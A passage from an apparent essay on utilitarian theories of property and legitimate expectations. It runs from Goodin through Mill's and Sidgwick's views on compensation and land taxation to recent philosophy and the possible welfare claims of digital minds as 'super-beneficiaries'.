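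When incomes are this unstable, people can reasonably count on keeping their present level of earnings only if they know that the state will replace what they lose. Goodin admits that expectations created by benefits cannot justify those benefits. He argues instead that instability makes a life worse. People whose plans are interrupted waste their early efforts, like the man who lost his orchard in the ninth year. People who have to prepare for every misfortune commit themselves to less, and others cannot depend on them as much. This would be true even if nobody expected the state to help, so the argument avoids the circularity.

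Goodin's argument supports weaker protection than Bentham wanted for owners. Goodin would replace nearly all of a sick worker's earnings for some months, but he thinks a person who will never work again should in time make new plans. He would still pay that person something in proportion to past earnings, because some commitments last for life. He also regards stability as one aim among several, thinks equality may outweigh it, and argues that compensation is compatible with some redistribution. If the aim is to let people plan, a landowner has much less reason to complain when the state gives him twenty years' notice of a higher tax than when it takes the same amount tomorrow.

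## Mill: security as the most vital interest

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), whose father James was Bentham's friend and disciple, also thought the state could fairly tax landowners more heavily in future, provided it left them their land's existing value. Like Bentham, he believed people need security more than almost anything else, but he drew different conclusions about property. His general argument is in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he tries to explain why justice seems more binding than ordinary usefulness.

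### Rights as claims on society

Mill says we call an act wrong only if we think someone ought to be punished for it, by the law, other people's disapproval or his own conscience. A wrong is also an injustice if it violates a particular person's right. A debtor who doesn't repay his creditor acts unjustly because the creditor has a right to the money. Someone who never gives to charity also fails in a duty, but he doesn't act unjustly, because he may choose whom to help and no particular beggar has a right to his money.

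On this account, a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it. Mill compares two men who each receive £300 a year. One earns it in competition with others in his profession. He has a right to compete without interference, but no right to the £300, because society has no duty to ensure that he keeps earning it. The other owns £10,000 of government stock that pays 3 per cent. He has a right to his £300 because society has taken on an obligation to provide it.

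Both men may count on their income equally, so expectation alone does not create a right. Under Bentham's disappointment-preventing principle, only the degree of each man's disappointment matters, so the two are treated alike. To deny the professional man protection from competitors, Bentham would have to invoke the exception by showing that customers gain more than the professional man loses.

Mill's only reason why society ought to defend anyone's rights is general utility. He admits that this sounds too weak to explain how strongly people feel about injustice. Part of the feeling, he thinks, is an animal desire to hit back, which becomes moral when people feel it only about harms that society has an interest in preventing. The rest comes from the importance of security, "the most vital of all interests". People can give up or replace most other good things, but nobody can do without security.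 If anyone who was briefly stronger than us could take everything we have, nothing would be worth having beyond the moment. People feel so much more strongly about security than about other interests that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and claims of justice seem to outweigh everything else.

This explains why the claims seem absolute, but Mill did not think they were. He wrote that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only doctor and force him to work. People then say that the theft is not unjust in this case, which lets them maintain that justice never gives way.

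### Broken promises and false friends

Mill gives disappointed expectation an important place in justice, calling it the principal wrong in a breach of promise or of friendship. Suppose a man nurses his friend through a fever, and the friend stays away when the man falls ill himself. Although the friend has taken nothing from him, Mill thinks few hurts are greater than when something we relied on completely fails us in an hour of need. The friend also encouraged the expectation, at least tacitly, by accepting help that people would seldom give if they expected nothing back.

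So Mill protects reasonable expectations, especially those raised by the person who later disappoints them. This avoids a difficulty in Bentham's rule, which seems to favour a thief who has grown attached to a stolen watch. Nobody encouraged the thief to think he could keep the watch, whereas a government that has upheld a family's title to its property for generations has encouraged the family to rely on that title, though not necessarily to expect that its taxes will never rise.

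### Equal happiness, not equal persons

The philosopher Herbert Spencer objected in *Social Statics* (1851) that utilitarians rely on a principle more basic than utility, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill answers in a note to *Utilitarianism* that utilitarians suppose only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whether the same person or different people feel them. He regards this as the principle of utility itself, not a premise behind it. He says that if the principle presupposes anything, it is that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities. Spencer wrote to Mill privately that he did not oppose utilitarianism, since he too thought happiness was the ultimate end.

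Mill's reply meets the objection, but it gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness rather than to people. If a dose of medicine would give Anne 5 units of happiness, or Ben and Clara 2 units each, Anne should have it on this view, even though it would help only one person instead of two. Ben counts equally only in the sense that a unit of his happiness is worth as much as a unit of anyone else's. Mill also allows for differences in "kind", because he held that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are better in quality than others. Anyone able to enjoy more of these could have a stronger claim for that reason too.

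In the main text, Mill goes further and infers that everyone has an equal claim to the means of happiness, except where the conditions of human life or the general interest set limits. This follows from the note only if he adds Bentham's assumption that people are roughly alike, or at least that nobody can tell who is different. Anyone who defends unequal wealth then bears the burden of proof, especially since Mill wants the limits "strictly construed".

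### What labour made and what nobody made

Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), examined which kinds of property could meet that burden. He based property on producers' right to what they have produced, which brings him closer to Thompson than to Bentham. But he rejected the complaint that factory workers make the whole product and receive only wages. Workers also need materials, machines and something to live on until the goods are ready, all of which come from somebody's earlier labour and saving. Whoever owns these things can fairly ask for a share of the product. Often the owner inherited them, but Mill thought the people who first saved them had been entitled to give them away.

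Mill also accepted that long possession gives a good title, even if the first owner was a thief. After a generation the witnesses are dead and the present holder has probably acquired the property honestly, so evicting him would usually do more harm than letting the old wrong stand. Mill refused to extend this to bad laws, because people repeat the wrong for as long as the law lasts. Bentham had wanted legislators to preserve even serfdom where people had come to depend on it.

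Land is different because nobody made it. I lose nothing when my neighbour keeps a chair he has made, since otherwise there would be no chair. But a child born in a country where every field has an owner is worse off for being shut out. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, Mill thought landownership in Britain arose to limit conflict, so its history did not justify it. The best argument for it is that people will drain a bog only if they can keep the benefit for many years. This justifies landlords' ownership only so far as they improve their land. Mill thought that many English landlords did not, and that Irish landlords, with a few exceptions, just took whatever the land produced.

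He therefore assigned the burden of proof differently for land and for things made by labour. An owner's power over things made by labour should be absolute unless he does positive harm to others. Any doubt about rights in land should count against the owner, who has to show that his exclusive right does positive good. A farmer can show this for a wheat field, but two dukes who had closed part of the Highlands to stop walkers disturbing the wild animals could not. Bentham had put the burden on anyone who wanted to override an expectation about any kind of property.

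### Paying the owner

Mill still would not let the state take land for nothing. He wrote that landowners have no right to the land but do have an indefeasible right to its money value or an equal yearly income. An owner with a special attachment to his property should get more than the market price. On these terms the state could buy out every landlord in the country, as it did a few whenever it approved a railway. Mill suggested that it might turn Irish tenants into owners who paid their former landlords a fixed yearly sum.

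Mill applied the same principle to slavery. He held that no just society could allow property in human beings, but he thought it "another wrong" to abolish it without fully compensating the owners, because the state itself had made slaves lawful property for generations. He praised the British law of 1833 for avoiding this wrong. Parliament paid the slave-owners £20 million and the freed people nothing. But if producers have a right to what they produce, the slaves had a far better claim to payment than their masters, which Mill did not discuss.

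He denied compensation where people had little reason to rely on the law. Merchants who lost money when a tariff changed had no claim, because everyone knew that tariffs varied from year to year. French notaries probably did have a claim, because they had paid high prices for a limited number of legal licences.

The American reformer Henry George thought landowners deserved no compensation. In *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he called private property in land an enormous wrong, like slavery. That comparison could not have persuaded Mill, who would have compensated slave-owners too. The two disagreed about who should pay for a wrong that the law has long approved. Mill's position is stronger for a man who bought a field last year with his wages than for a family that has lived on its rents for three centuries.

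### Rents that rise while the landlord sleeps

Later in the *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill proposed that the state tax future increases in rent. As towns grow, he argued, landlords become richer "as it were in their sleep". The state would first value all the land in the country and exempt that value from the tax. Later it would estimate how much the growth of society had added, leave a wide margin for error, and tax some of the increase. Owners would keep whatever their own improvements had added.

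Mill considered the objection that buyers had already paid for the prospect of rising rents. He replied that they would suffer no injustice if the state secured them the present market price, which includes the value of everything they expected. This is a more demanding condition than it looks. If next year's rent is R, buyers want a yearly return r, and everyone expects rent to grow at a yearly rate g for ever, the price is

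P = R/(r − g)

For a rent of £100, a return of 5 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, this gives a price of £3,333. Without expected growth, the price would be £2,000. So a tax that took every future increase would cost the owner £1,333 on the day Parliament announced it, even though his present rent was safe. A tax that left the price at £3,333 could fall only on increases that nobody had foreseen.

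Mill used this effect to attack a proposed special tax on land and investments. A 10 per cent tax on a steady rent of £100 leaves £90, so the price of the land falls from £2,000 to £1,800. Later buyers still get a 5 per cent return because they pay less for the land. Mill called the tax equivalent to confiscation because the whole burden falls on whoever owned the land when the tax began, even if he sells it at once.

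Mill dealt with the difficulty in the *Programme of the Land Tenure Reform Association, with an Explanatory Statement* (1871). An owner who disliked the tax could sell his land to the state at its market value when the law passed. Mill thought the nation would still gain, because private buyers pay little for distant profits, while the state is "immortal" and can wait. If the state borrows the £3,333 purchase price at 3 per cent, the first year's rent exactly covers the interest, and every later increase in rent is profit.

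But the state would also take on the risk that rents might fall. Mill would even have let owners who kept their land change their minds later and claim the original price. British farm rents fell heavily in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, so under his scheme the state would have had to buy a great deal of land for more than it was worth. Mill meant the plan to reclaim landlords' unearned gains, but it would also have protected them from the losses they in fact bore.

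### Earned and unearned fortunes

Mill opposed taxing larger incomes at higher rates, which he thought punished people for working harder and saving more than their neighbours. He preferred to exempt the first £50 or so, enough for necessities, and tax the rest at one rate. He doubted that anyone could tell whether losing £1,000 matters less to a man with £10,000 than losing £100 does to a man with £1,000, though on the illustrative curve the two losses are equal.

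However, Mill was wrong to add that equal sacrifices make the total sacrifice as small as possible. On the same curve, taking £100 from an income of £1,000 and £10 from an income of £100 reduces happiness by 0.031 units. Taking the whole £110 from the richer person reduces it by 0.017. A utilitarian defence of a single rate must therefore rely on its effects on work and saving.

Those effects gave Mill less reason to spare heirs, who had not earned what they received. He thought property includes the freedom to leave one's goods to anyone, but nobody has a right to inherit. Bentham had excluded uncles and cousins when there was no will, and Mill excluded brothers and sisters too, observing that people expect such inheritances only because the law provides them. He thought parents owe their children an education and a fair start but not riches. He also rejected the compulsory shares for children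 that Bentham had favoured.

Mill wanted to limit how much any one person could receive, by will or by inheritance, to enough for "comfortable independence". An owner could still give away everything, as long as no one received more than that. He thought five times as much would add little to an heir's happiness compared with the good the other four-fifths could do elsewhere. He would also have taxed large legacies at rising rates, as high as possible without driving people to hide their property.

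The limit on inheritance takes nothing from anyone who has earned a fortune, but it would disappoint a son who had grown up expecting the whole estate. Mill allowed that children raised in luxury generally have a claim to more than others, though he warned that people stretch this claim too far. He thought a younger son had no grievance if he had to work before he could afford to marry.

### Person and possessions

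Mill's argument for security gives the person more weight than possessions. In *Utilitarianism* he ranks aggression and the abuse of power over someone as the clearest injustices, followed by withholding what a person is due. He would allow theft, or briefly kidnapping a doctor, to save a life. In the *Principles of Political Economy*, he denies that someone with ten times as much property receives ten times as much protection from the state. If that protection disappeared, he says, the weakest in mind or body would suffer most and would almost certainly become slaves.

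Mill's reason for giving security special importance also applies less well to property. He contrasts security with goods that people can give up or replace, and most possessions are such goods. His own plan for landlords assumes that money can replace an estate, whereas no payment could replace a life. Nobody can do without the assurance that others will not seize things at will, but owners still have this assurance when the state buys land at its full price or announces a limit on future legacies.

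Some possessions come much closer than others to being as important as personal safety. A carpenter who may lose his tools tomorrow, or a widow who may lose her only income, cannot plan even a modest life. Mill's argument strongly supports protecting the tools and the income, but gives much weaker support for protecting a duke's fortieth farm. Mill's rule of compensation, however, protects the value of all three equally.

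### How far Mill departs from Bentham

Mill held that the state must respect the present value of an owner's expectations, but may change the form of his property and claim future gains. In the unfinished *Chapters on Socialism*, he treats even the choice between private and common ownership of land and capital as a question of which makes people happier. Bentham had already proposed abolishing useless posts and compensating their holders in full. But he treated compensation as a way to carry out particular reforms, while Mill was prepared to extend it to the owners of all the land in the country.

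Scholars disagree about whether Bentham and Mill also had different theories of justice. Postema reads Bentham as telling judges to weigh expectations against everything else in each case, but he follows Lyons in reading Mill as holding that an act is wrong only if a rule that penalized it would be justified, so that a small gain in happiness is no reason to violate a right. Kelly replies that this contrast disappears on a closer reading, because both men used settled entitlements to promote happiness indirectly. Rosen (2003), in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, also finds great continuity between them and rejects the common view that Mill superseded a much narrower Bentham.

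Kelly even sees an advantage in Bentham's refusal to speak of moral rights. If a tenant's moral right to the shed he has built just means that society ought to protect his possession of it, the right cannot also be the reason for that protection. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses such rights to settle an argument, but in his general account Mill always gives utility as the reason.

Kelly and Rosen have the better case about the structure of the two theories, since Mill's account of security could almost be Bentham's. Mill and Bentham differ more about what security has to cover. According to Jonathan Riley, Mill thought that society's rules create security by giving people rights to the things essential to their welfare, so that they can count on having them. Bentham's principle begins with whatever people count on, whether or not it is essential. A landlord may count on next century's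 rents as firmly as a labourer counts on his cottage, but only the labourer needs what he is counting on.

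## Sidgwick: normal expectations and two kinds of justice

Mill wanted to protect reasonable expectations but said little about what makes an expectation reasonable. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for an answer in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, but before arguing for utilitarianism he examined the moral beliefs most people share, which he called Common Sense, to see whether they contain principles precise enough to live by. He thought no moral term was harder to define than justice.

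### From promises to normal expectations

Sidgwick says we call a man just if he gives equal care to every claim he recognises as valid. But an impartial man can still be wrong about which claims are valid. The clearest valid claims come from contract. A builder who has promised to mend my roof by Friday ought to do it even if no court would make him.

People also speak of implied contracts and "tacit understandings", and Sidgwick noticed that a tacit understanding can be either of two things. The builder may have done something that amounts to a promise, such as measuring the roof and ordering slates. Or I may only expect him to come, and he may know it. He has no general duty to correct every mistaken belief about him, but if most people in my position would have expected him, he has some obligation to come, though a weaker and vaguer one than a promise would create. Expectations of this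 kind are normal expectations, and people commonly think that justice includes fulfilling them.

Many such expectations come from custom, which is a poor guide to what anyone owes. Customs change, and while one is dying out, nobody can say whether it still binds. And a foolish custom can end only if people break it, even though this disappoints others. If wedding guests in a village have always given the couple a sheep, for example, the first guest to bring a clock instead will disappoint them.

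Sidgwick gives an example in which ordinary opinion seems to contradict itself. If a poor man stops buying from a tradesman because the tradesman has become a Quaker, people may think this unreasonable but hardly call it unjust. If a rich country gentleman does the same to a poor neighbour, many will call it unjust persecution. Neither customer had promised anything, and both acted from the same motive. Sidgwick thought the cases differed only in how much disappointment they caused, so people who distinguish between them are judging by consequences. But these people may instead be objecting to the gentleman's use of power that the poor man lacks.

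Nobody can say exactly what a customer owes a shop he has used for ten years. Sidgwick placed such partial claims in a "dim borderland". They troubled him because people think of justice as exact, and of a just man as someone who gives precisely what he owes.

### Expectations as a test of law

Sidgwick considered whether, if justice between neighbours means meeting normal expectations, a just law is one that does not run counter to "natural and normal expectations". He found this test circular, because law is itself a main source of those expectations. People choose their trades, homes and investments on the assumption that most laws will stay as they are, which is sensible because legislatures usually change only a small part of the law at a time. Almost any reform therefore disappoints someone, and an old law passes the test simply because it is old. Slavery would pass in a country where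 people had owned slaves for centuries. Yet people do become convinced that old laws are unjust, and Sidgwick thought this was one of the great causes of legal change.

People also don't treat every expectation that law creates as a claim. Sidgwick points out that nobody thinks custom can give a man a right to lenient punishment. A burglar who counted on six months in prison has no grievance if Parliament has since announced a sentence of a year.

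The state can compensate some of the people whose expectations it disappoints by changing the law, but it can't compensate them all. Sidgwick compared expectations to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which grow fainter as they spread. If Parliament bans a poisonous dye, the manufacturer loses his factory, his workers lose their wages, and the baker who served them loses his customers. Sidgwick knew of no self-evident principle for deciding which of these losses are injustices and which are merely hardships.

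Sidgwick then tried judging law by expectations that come from elsewhere in social life. For example, when a landowner's children have all grown up in the same luxury, it seems harsh for the eldest son to inherit everything, because family life has created an expectation that conflicts with the law. But this doesn't explain the conviction that slavery is unjust, since nothing in the established order of a slave-holding society led people to expect that slaves would go free.

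Sidgwick concluded that the word "natural" obscured the problem because it can mean either what usually happens or what would happen in an ideal society. People had confused the two because they believed that God had originally made the natural world as it ought to be. Without that belief, we have to distinguish what people do expect from what they ought to be able to expect. We can condemn a long-established law only by appealing to what people ought to be able to expect, and working that out requires some standard other than expectation.

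### Conservative and ideal justice

Sidgwick therefore found two elements in the common idea of justice, besides making amends for injuries. Conservative justice means keeping to laws, contracts and definite understandings, imposing the penalties the law has announced, and fulfilling normal expectations. Ideal justice means distributing benefits and burdens by a principle that ought to govern society, whether or not it ever has. He called reconciling the two the chief problem of political justice.

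Sidgwick found ideal justice even harder to define. One popular ideal is equal freedom from interference. He found it attractive in the abstract but did not see how to derive a right to property from it. A man who fences a field keeps others out even when he isn't using it, so people would be freer, in the strict sense, if nobody owned anything. The ideal also doesn't determine how much land a man may claim by using it. A hunter uses far more land than a shepherd, and a shepherd more than a farmer.

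Sidgwick added that someone born without property, in a country where nearly everything has an owner, is less free than if nobody had appropriated anything. Defenders of property reply that such a person can sell his labour and live better than he could alone. Sidgwick answered that some people cannot find work, and that if material goods can make up for lost freedom, freedom cannot be the only aim of a just distribution.

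The other ideal is to reward people according to desert. Sidgwick thought this came closer to what most people mean by justice, but it is unclear what people deserve to be rewarded for, and he asked whether it should be effort or results. If one bricklayer lays twice as many bricks as another with the same effort, he may owe the difference to a strong body and a good teacher.

### How much each expectation counts

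Later in the *Methods*, Sidgwick considers the same claims from a utilitarian standpoint. He holds that disappointing any expectation is an evil, so far as it goes. The evil is greater if the person felt very secure, because the disappointment shakes his trust in other people more. It is many times greater if others generally regard the expectation as normal and reasonable, because everyone who hears of the disappointment loses some trust too.

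Unlike Bentham's disappointment rule, Sidgwick's account gives little weight to a thief's fondness for a stolen watch. Making the thief return it alarms only other thieves, because other people don't think he was entitled to count on keeping it.

The same reasoning explains when promises bind. Sidgwick held that the obligation comes from the expectations a promise produces, not from the words. People condemn a man more for breaking a promise that others have acted on than for breaking a pledge to give up drink. A promise obtained by fraud has much less force, because letting swindlers rely on such promises encourages fraud.

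On this view, nobody has to find the exact point where hardship becomes injustice, because the change is gradual. Changing one's grocer is usually worth the harm it causes, but breaking a definite contract almost never is. When conservatives and reformers disagree about a law, Sidgwick thinks the common notion of justice cannot settle the dispute, because it contains both sides. A utilitarian instead weighs the damage to settled expectations against the benefits of a fairer distribution.

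Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick's case against non-utilitarian duties fails, largely because he did not clearly grasp the idea of prima facie duties, which W. D. Ross later introduced. These duties bind us other things being equal but can give way to stronger ones. Someone who accepts this idea can say that we have a real duty to meet normal expectations, even though it has no exact limits and sometimes yields. This is a good reply to Sidgwick's complaint about vagueness, especially since his own method is also inexact. No one can measure how much trust a village loses when the gentleman changes his grocer. But a utilitarian at least knows what he is trying to estimate, while Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement.

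Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, criticizes Sidgwick on different grounds, for giving too much weight to common sentiments when he applied the principle of utility. Miller's examples are secession and colonialism, but the same problem can arise with expectations. If an expectation matters many times more when most people think it reasonable, a popular privilege gets much more protection than a resented one that does the same damage. A utilitarian must still count the suffering of those whom the privilege harms. Even in a country where nearly everyone accepts serfdom, the serfs' misery should count for more than the lord's disappointment at losing his privilege, though that disappointment may count for a great deal.

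### Property and payment for losses

In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Sidgwick agreed with Mill that the argument from labour does not directly justify owning land and other natural resources. The state may therefore regulate such property in the general interest. Sidgwick noted that most modern states already regulated land tenure and limited what people could leave by will. He also thought that private appropriation of natural resources made opportunities less equal, and that the state could make up for this by helping poorer people to work more productively.

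When a government disappoints what Sidgwick called "legitimate expectations", it risks causing much the same evils as a thief does, the pain of disappointment and a wider insecurity. An individual whose land the state needs has the strongest claim to compensation. Sidgwick thought the state could force a sale if the public need was urgent, even if the owner refused every offer. The owner should receive what the land is worth to him, including the customers a shopkeeper would lose by moving, but not the extra value created by the state's own need. Compensation for sentimental value should reflect only the attachment an average person would feel to that kind of property. This allows something extra for a family home, but probably nothing for a warehouse, even if its owner loves it.

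Sidgwick was stricter than Bentham about abolished posts. He thought a man who held his post on condition of good behaviour should keep his full salary, provided he remained willing to work for it. A man who held his post at the government's pleasure should get nothing, because his terms gave him no reason to count on keeping the salary.

Harder cases arise when the state abolishes a whole class of rights, such as a monopoly or the ownership of slaves. Sidgwick thought compensation was due in principle if people had regarded the right as normally permanent and the loss was substantial and clear. Mill had demanded full compensation, but this gives owners a motive to exploit the right as harshly as possible while abolition approaches, because higher profits support a larger claim. Sidgwick therefore wanted payment to match what the owner would earn by exercising the right more humanely. Suppose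 a slave-owner makes £50 a year by working a man to exhaustion and would make £30 if he did not. At 5 per cent interest, Sidgwick's rule reduces the payment from £1,000 to £600.

If every use of a right does serious harm, as with the slave trade, Sidgwick would compensate the owners only enough to relieve severe hardship. Insecurity is then useful because it discourages people from entering the business. He admitted that owners in other industries might fear the public would suddenly turn against them too, but replied that moral opinion changes slowly, so owners have a long warning.

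### A tax exemption

Suppose a country taxes its 2,000 flour mills. A law passed a century ago exempts 100 mills in one valley, and the other 1,900 pay £20 a year each. A reformer proposes to charge every mill £19, which would raise the same £38,000. Each valley miller would lose £19 a year, and each of the others would gain £1.

Conservative justice favours the valley's millers, who have relied on the exemption all their lives. Some paid extra for their mills because of it. At 5 per cent interest, a saving of £19 a year for ever is worth £380. Their claim would be much stronger if it rested on a definite agreement, for example if the state had granted the exemption in return for maintaining a flood wall.

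If there was no such bargain, ideal justice favours the reformer. Sidgwick reports that people commonly think a perfectly just tax would burden everyone equally, and the valley millers have done nothing to deserve a lighter burden. Exempting a mill because of where it stands seems nearly as arbitrary as conscripting only red-haired men, an example Sidgwick gives of an arbitrary law.

Compensation cannot satisfy both sides, because paying each valley miller £19 a year would cost £1,900, exactly what the other millers gain. Sidgwick therefore held that nobody has a general claim to compensation when a tax reform is meant to share the burden more fairly, since full payment would defeat that purpose. He thought differently about reforms that only remove a technical defect. Suppose the state spends £500 a year on inspectors who stop other millers from passing off their flour as the valley's. If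 it only wants to save this money, it can charge every mill £20, cut the valley's other taxes by the same amount, and still keep the £500.

This is hard to reconcile with what Sidgwick says about other legal rights. A miller who paid £380 for his tax exemption has lost something with a definite market value, much like a monopoly, and Sidgwick would compensate the owner of a monopoly. One difference between tax exemptions and other legal rights is that the state can pay slave-owners and still free the slaves, whereas the aim of a tax reform is the distribution of money itself. Another is that people seldom have reason to think a tax will never change, though an exemption that has lasted a century is nearly an exception.

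A utilitarian has to estimate the effects. If every mill earns £200 a year before tax, the illustrative curve gives a yearly loss of 1.45 units of happiness for the valley millers together and a yearly gain of 1.52 for the others. The net gain is only about 0.08 units a year because the millers' incomes are so similar. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, disappointment adds another 2 units of harm. But disappointment fades, and later buyers will pay less for valley mills, while the gain returns every year. If all the extra harm comes in the first year, the yearly gains offset it in about 26 years.

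Two further effects could easily change this result. Sidgwick thought that people strongly dislike being worse off than others, especially for no good reason. If resenting the exemption reduces each of the other millers' happiness as much as losing £1 a year would, ending the exemption makes up for the disappointment in about fifteen months. But the reform may also alarm people who hold other old privileges. If their alarm comes to 5 units, the reform takes more than four years to make up for the disappointment and alarm if we count the resentment, and about 89 years if we don't.

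The legislator can also reduce the harm by delaying the change. If the exemption ends in twenty years, a valley mill immediately loses about £143 in value instead of £380, and anyone who buys one in the meantime knows the exemption will end.

### Legitimate expectations in recent philosophy

The circularity Sidgwick found is still a problem. The legal scholar Bailey Kuklin lists circularity among the main features of the "reasonable expectations" that American courts appeal to in contract, property and injury cases. Philosophers have recently tried to specify more precisely which expectations a government must respect.

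Brown (2017), in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, describes a legitimate expectation as both a prediction that a government will do something and a belief that it should, where the person has good grounds for both. He rejects the view, which he finds in Bentham, that legal backing is what makes an expectation legitimate. That view does not explain why law should have this effect, and people can also reasonably rely on custom, as when families build homes on derelict land whose owners have never tried to remove anyone. Some philosophers instead require that institutions be just, but then people in an unjust society would have hardly any legitimate expectations.

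Brown's own test is whether the government caused the expectation. If an agency is responsible for a decision and leads someone to expect a certain result, whether on purpose, carelessly or inadvertently, it has a prima facie duty to deliver that result. Suppose a council tells a family that their daughter has a place at a school, and the family moves to be near it. They have a claim on the council even if it had no legal power to offer the place. If the council had taken reasonable steps to warn them that its plans might change, they might have no claim.

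This removes part of the circularity, because we can find out whether officials misled someone without first deciding what the law ought to be. But Brown designed the test for administrative agencies, and the circularity returns if we apply it to legislatures. A legislature that permits slavery is responsible for the slave-owner's expectations, and it could escape responsibility for anyone's by attaching a warning to every statute. To prevent that, we would have to decide how stable the law ought to be, and we can't do that by asking who caused which belief.

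Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, consider people in rich countries who expect to keep emitting greenhouse gases at their present rate. In 2000, industrialised countries emitted 11.4 tons of carbon dioxide per person. Meyer and Sanklecha calculate that limiting warming to 2.0–2.4 degrees would require a world average of 0.6–2 tons. They call an expectation epistemically legitimate if it rests on an accurate picture of the present and its holder has no good reason to foresee a radical change. Such an expectation is close to Sidgwick's normal expectation and depends on existing law in the same way.

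They therefore ask separately when a state may force people to give up such an expectation, and answer that a legitimate state may enforce any legitimate law. As Brown reads them, people's old expectations stop being legitimate once the state has made such a law. This avoids the circle, but it means that expectations can no longer show a law to be unjust. It also leaves open what the state owes to people who planned their lives around the old law. Meyer and Sanklecha (2014), in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, argue that upsetting these people's plans would harm them significantly.

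Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, are more specific about which losses matter. They think an expectation may justify some departure from what justice would otherwise require if frustrating it would undermine a person's ability to plan, infringe his basic rights or cause him extreme losses. They also want governments to give people notice. This standard avoids circularity for the same reason as Goodin's argument about unstable incomes. It would give more protection to a valley miller who faces ruin than to one who would be £19 a year poorer.

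In *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, Green (2020) doubts that the concept of legitimate expectations is useful for judging changes in legislation. He accepts that tacit understandings can bind people who share a practice. If two housemates have always taken turns to cook on Fridays, one of them can't simply go out when it is her turn. But a legislature makes general rules for millions of strangers and has no such understanding with each of them. In his thesis, *Who should get what when governments change the rules*, Green (2019) argues that existing theories tend to protect people who lose from a reform either completely or not at all. He would weigh the reform's effects on well-being and fairness, and would often give people time and help to adapt.

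None of these philosophers shows how we could judge from expectations alone whether a law is just. They avoid the circularity of the test Sidgwick rejected by adding another standard, as he did with utility. A utilitarian can count expectations even though law creates them, because he treats disappointment as a harm caused by reform and not as proof that the reform is unjust. But he must also ask, as in the reply to Kaplow, how well people live once they have adapted to a law.

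## How greater welfare capacity changes the calculation

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick usually weighed an owner's loss against gains to people who felt things about as strongly as he did. Thompson conceded that someone who could prove he enjoyed indefinitely more happiness than everyone else would have the better claim, but he did not expect anyone to prove it. Some philosophers now think engineers may build such a being in the form of a digital mind, a computer system with experiences of its own, such as pleasure or distress. Bentham counted every creature that can suffer, so his theory has to count a digital mind's happiness too.

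### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from each sacrifice other people make than they lose. He raised it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving the monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests would count for more because they had a higher moral status than humans. Bentham's theory does not allow for super-patients, because it values equal amounts of happiness equally, whoever feels them.

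A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by running fast. Computer chips perform millions of steps in the time a human neuron takes to fire once, and Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. At first, doubling its speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so each extra pound buys about as much experience as the one before, and Bentham's curve of happiness against wealth would hardly flatten for such a mind.

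Digital minds might also enjoy things more. Bentham thought that each addition to a person's wealth adds less happiness, partly because people stop noticing what they have always had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build digital minds without the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, doubts that such a mind could function, because it might repeat one pleasure forever. But he grants that if pleasure is all that matters, as Bentham believed, a mind that did this could still have an enormously good life.

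More speculatively, engineers might produce stronger pleasures than a human brain can have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that there was little evolutionary pressure for human pleasure to become as intense as pain. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If pain is stronger because it had to prompt faster action, nothing obviously prevents a designed mind from feeling pleasure as strongly as pain.

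On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a digital mind could also benefit from having wants that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a wish that at least fourteen stars exist and a wish that somebody press a particular red button. Such wants give little support to a claim on anyone's property, because a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist already has what it wants and would gain nothing from another £100. They could make it easy to create many satisfied minds, but that is a reason to create more minds rather than to give more to existing ones. Bentham would count a satisfied wish only if it brought pleasure.

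### One great gain or many small ones

Shulman and Bostrom's list begins with copying. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate a program quickly, so a few digital minds could soon outnumber humanity. Mathers objects that this does not make any of them a super-beneficiary. A million copies may be happier in total than the people of a small town, although each copy gets no more happiness from a pound than a person does. A large total also does not show that the copies as a group use resources more efficiently than people.

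Mathers is right, and his distinction matters a great deal for Bentham, who already had an answer to large numbers of ordinary claimants. Suppose a man with £1,000 a year gives up £100, and 100 digital minds, each with £10 a year and as sensitive as he is, receive £1 each. On the illustrative curve, where each tenfold rise in income adds a third of a unit of happiness, they gain 1.38 units in total and he loses 0.015. Since 100 labourers on the same income would gain exactly as much, this is the old case for levelling, and Bentham's arguments about alarm and lost work still apply.

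Bentham could say that poor relief stops once everyone has enough to live on. Copying removes that safeguard, because a population that copies itself whenever it has something to spare may never reach that point. Shulman and Bostrom expect that producers might keep making digital minds until the minds' wages barely covered their running costs, and that the minds' claims on public money would then have no practical limit.

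Digital minds may also take fewer resources to sustain. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Here the group really would be more efficient, even if no member felt anything more strongly than a person does. Mathers complains that they offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain beyond the expectation that hardware costs will keep falling.

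How much the interests of digital minds matter depends on more than how many there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) focuses on the number of individuals and treats their importance for welfare as a separate question, which may depend on whether they are conscious or feel things as good or bad. Digital minds might, for example, have strong desires but few conscious experiences, in which case Bentham would give even a billion of them very little weight.

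### What experts expected in 2025

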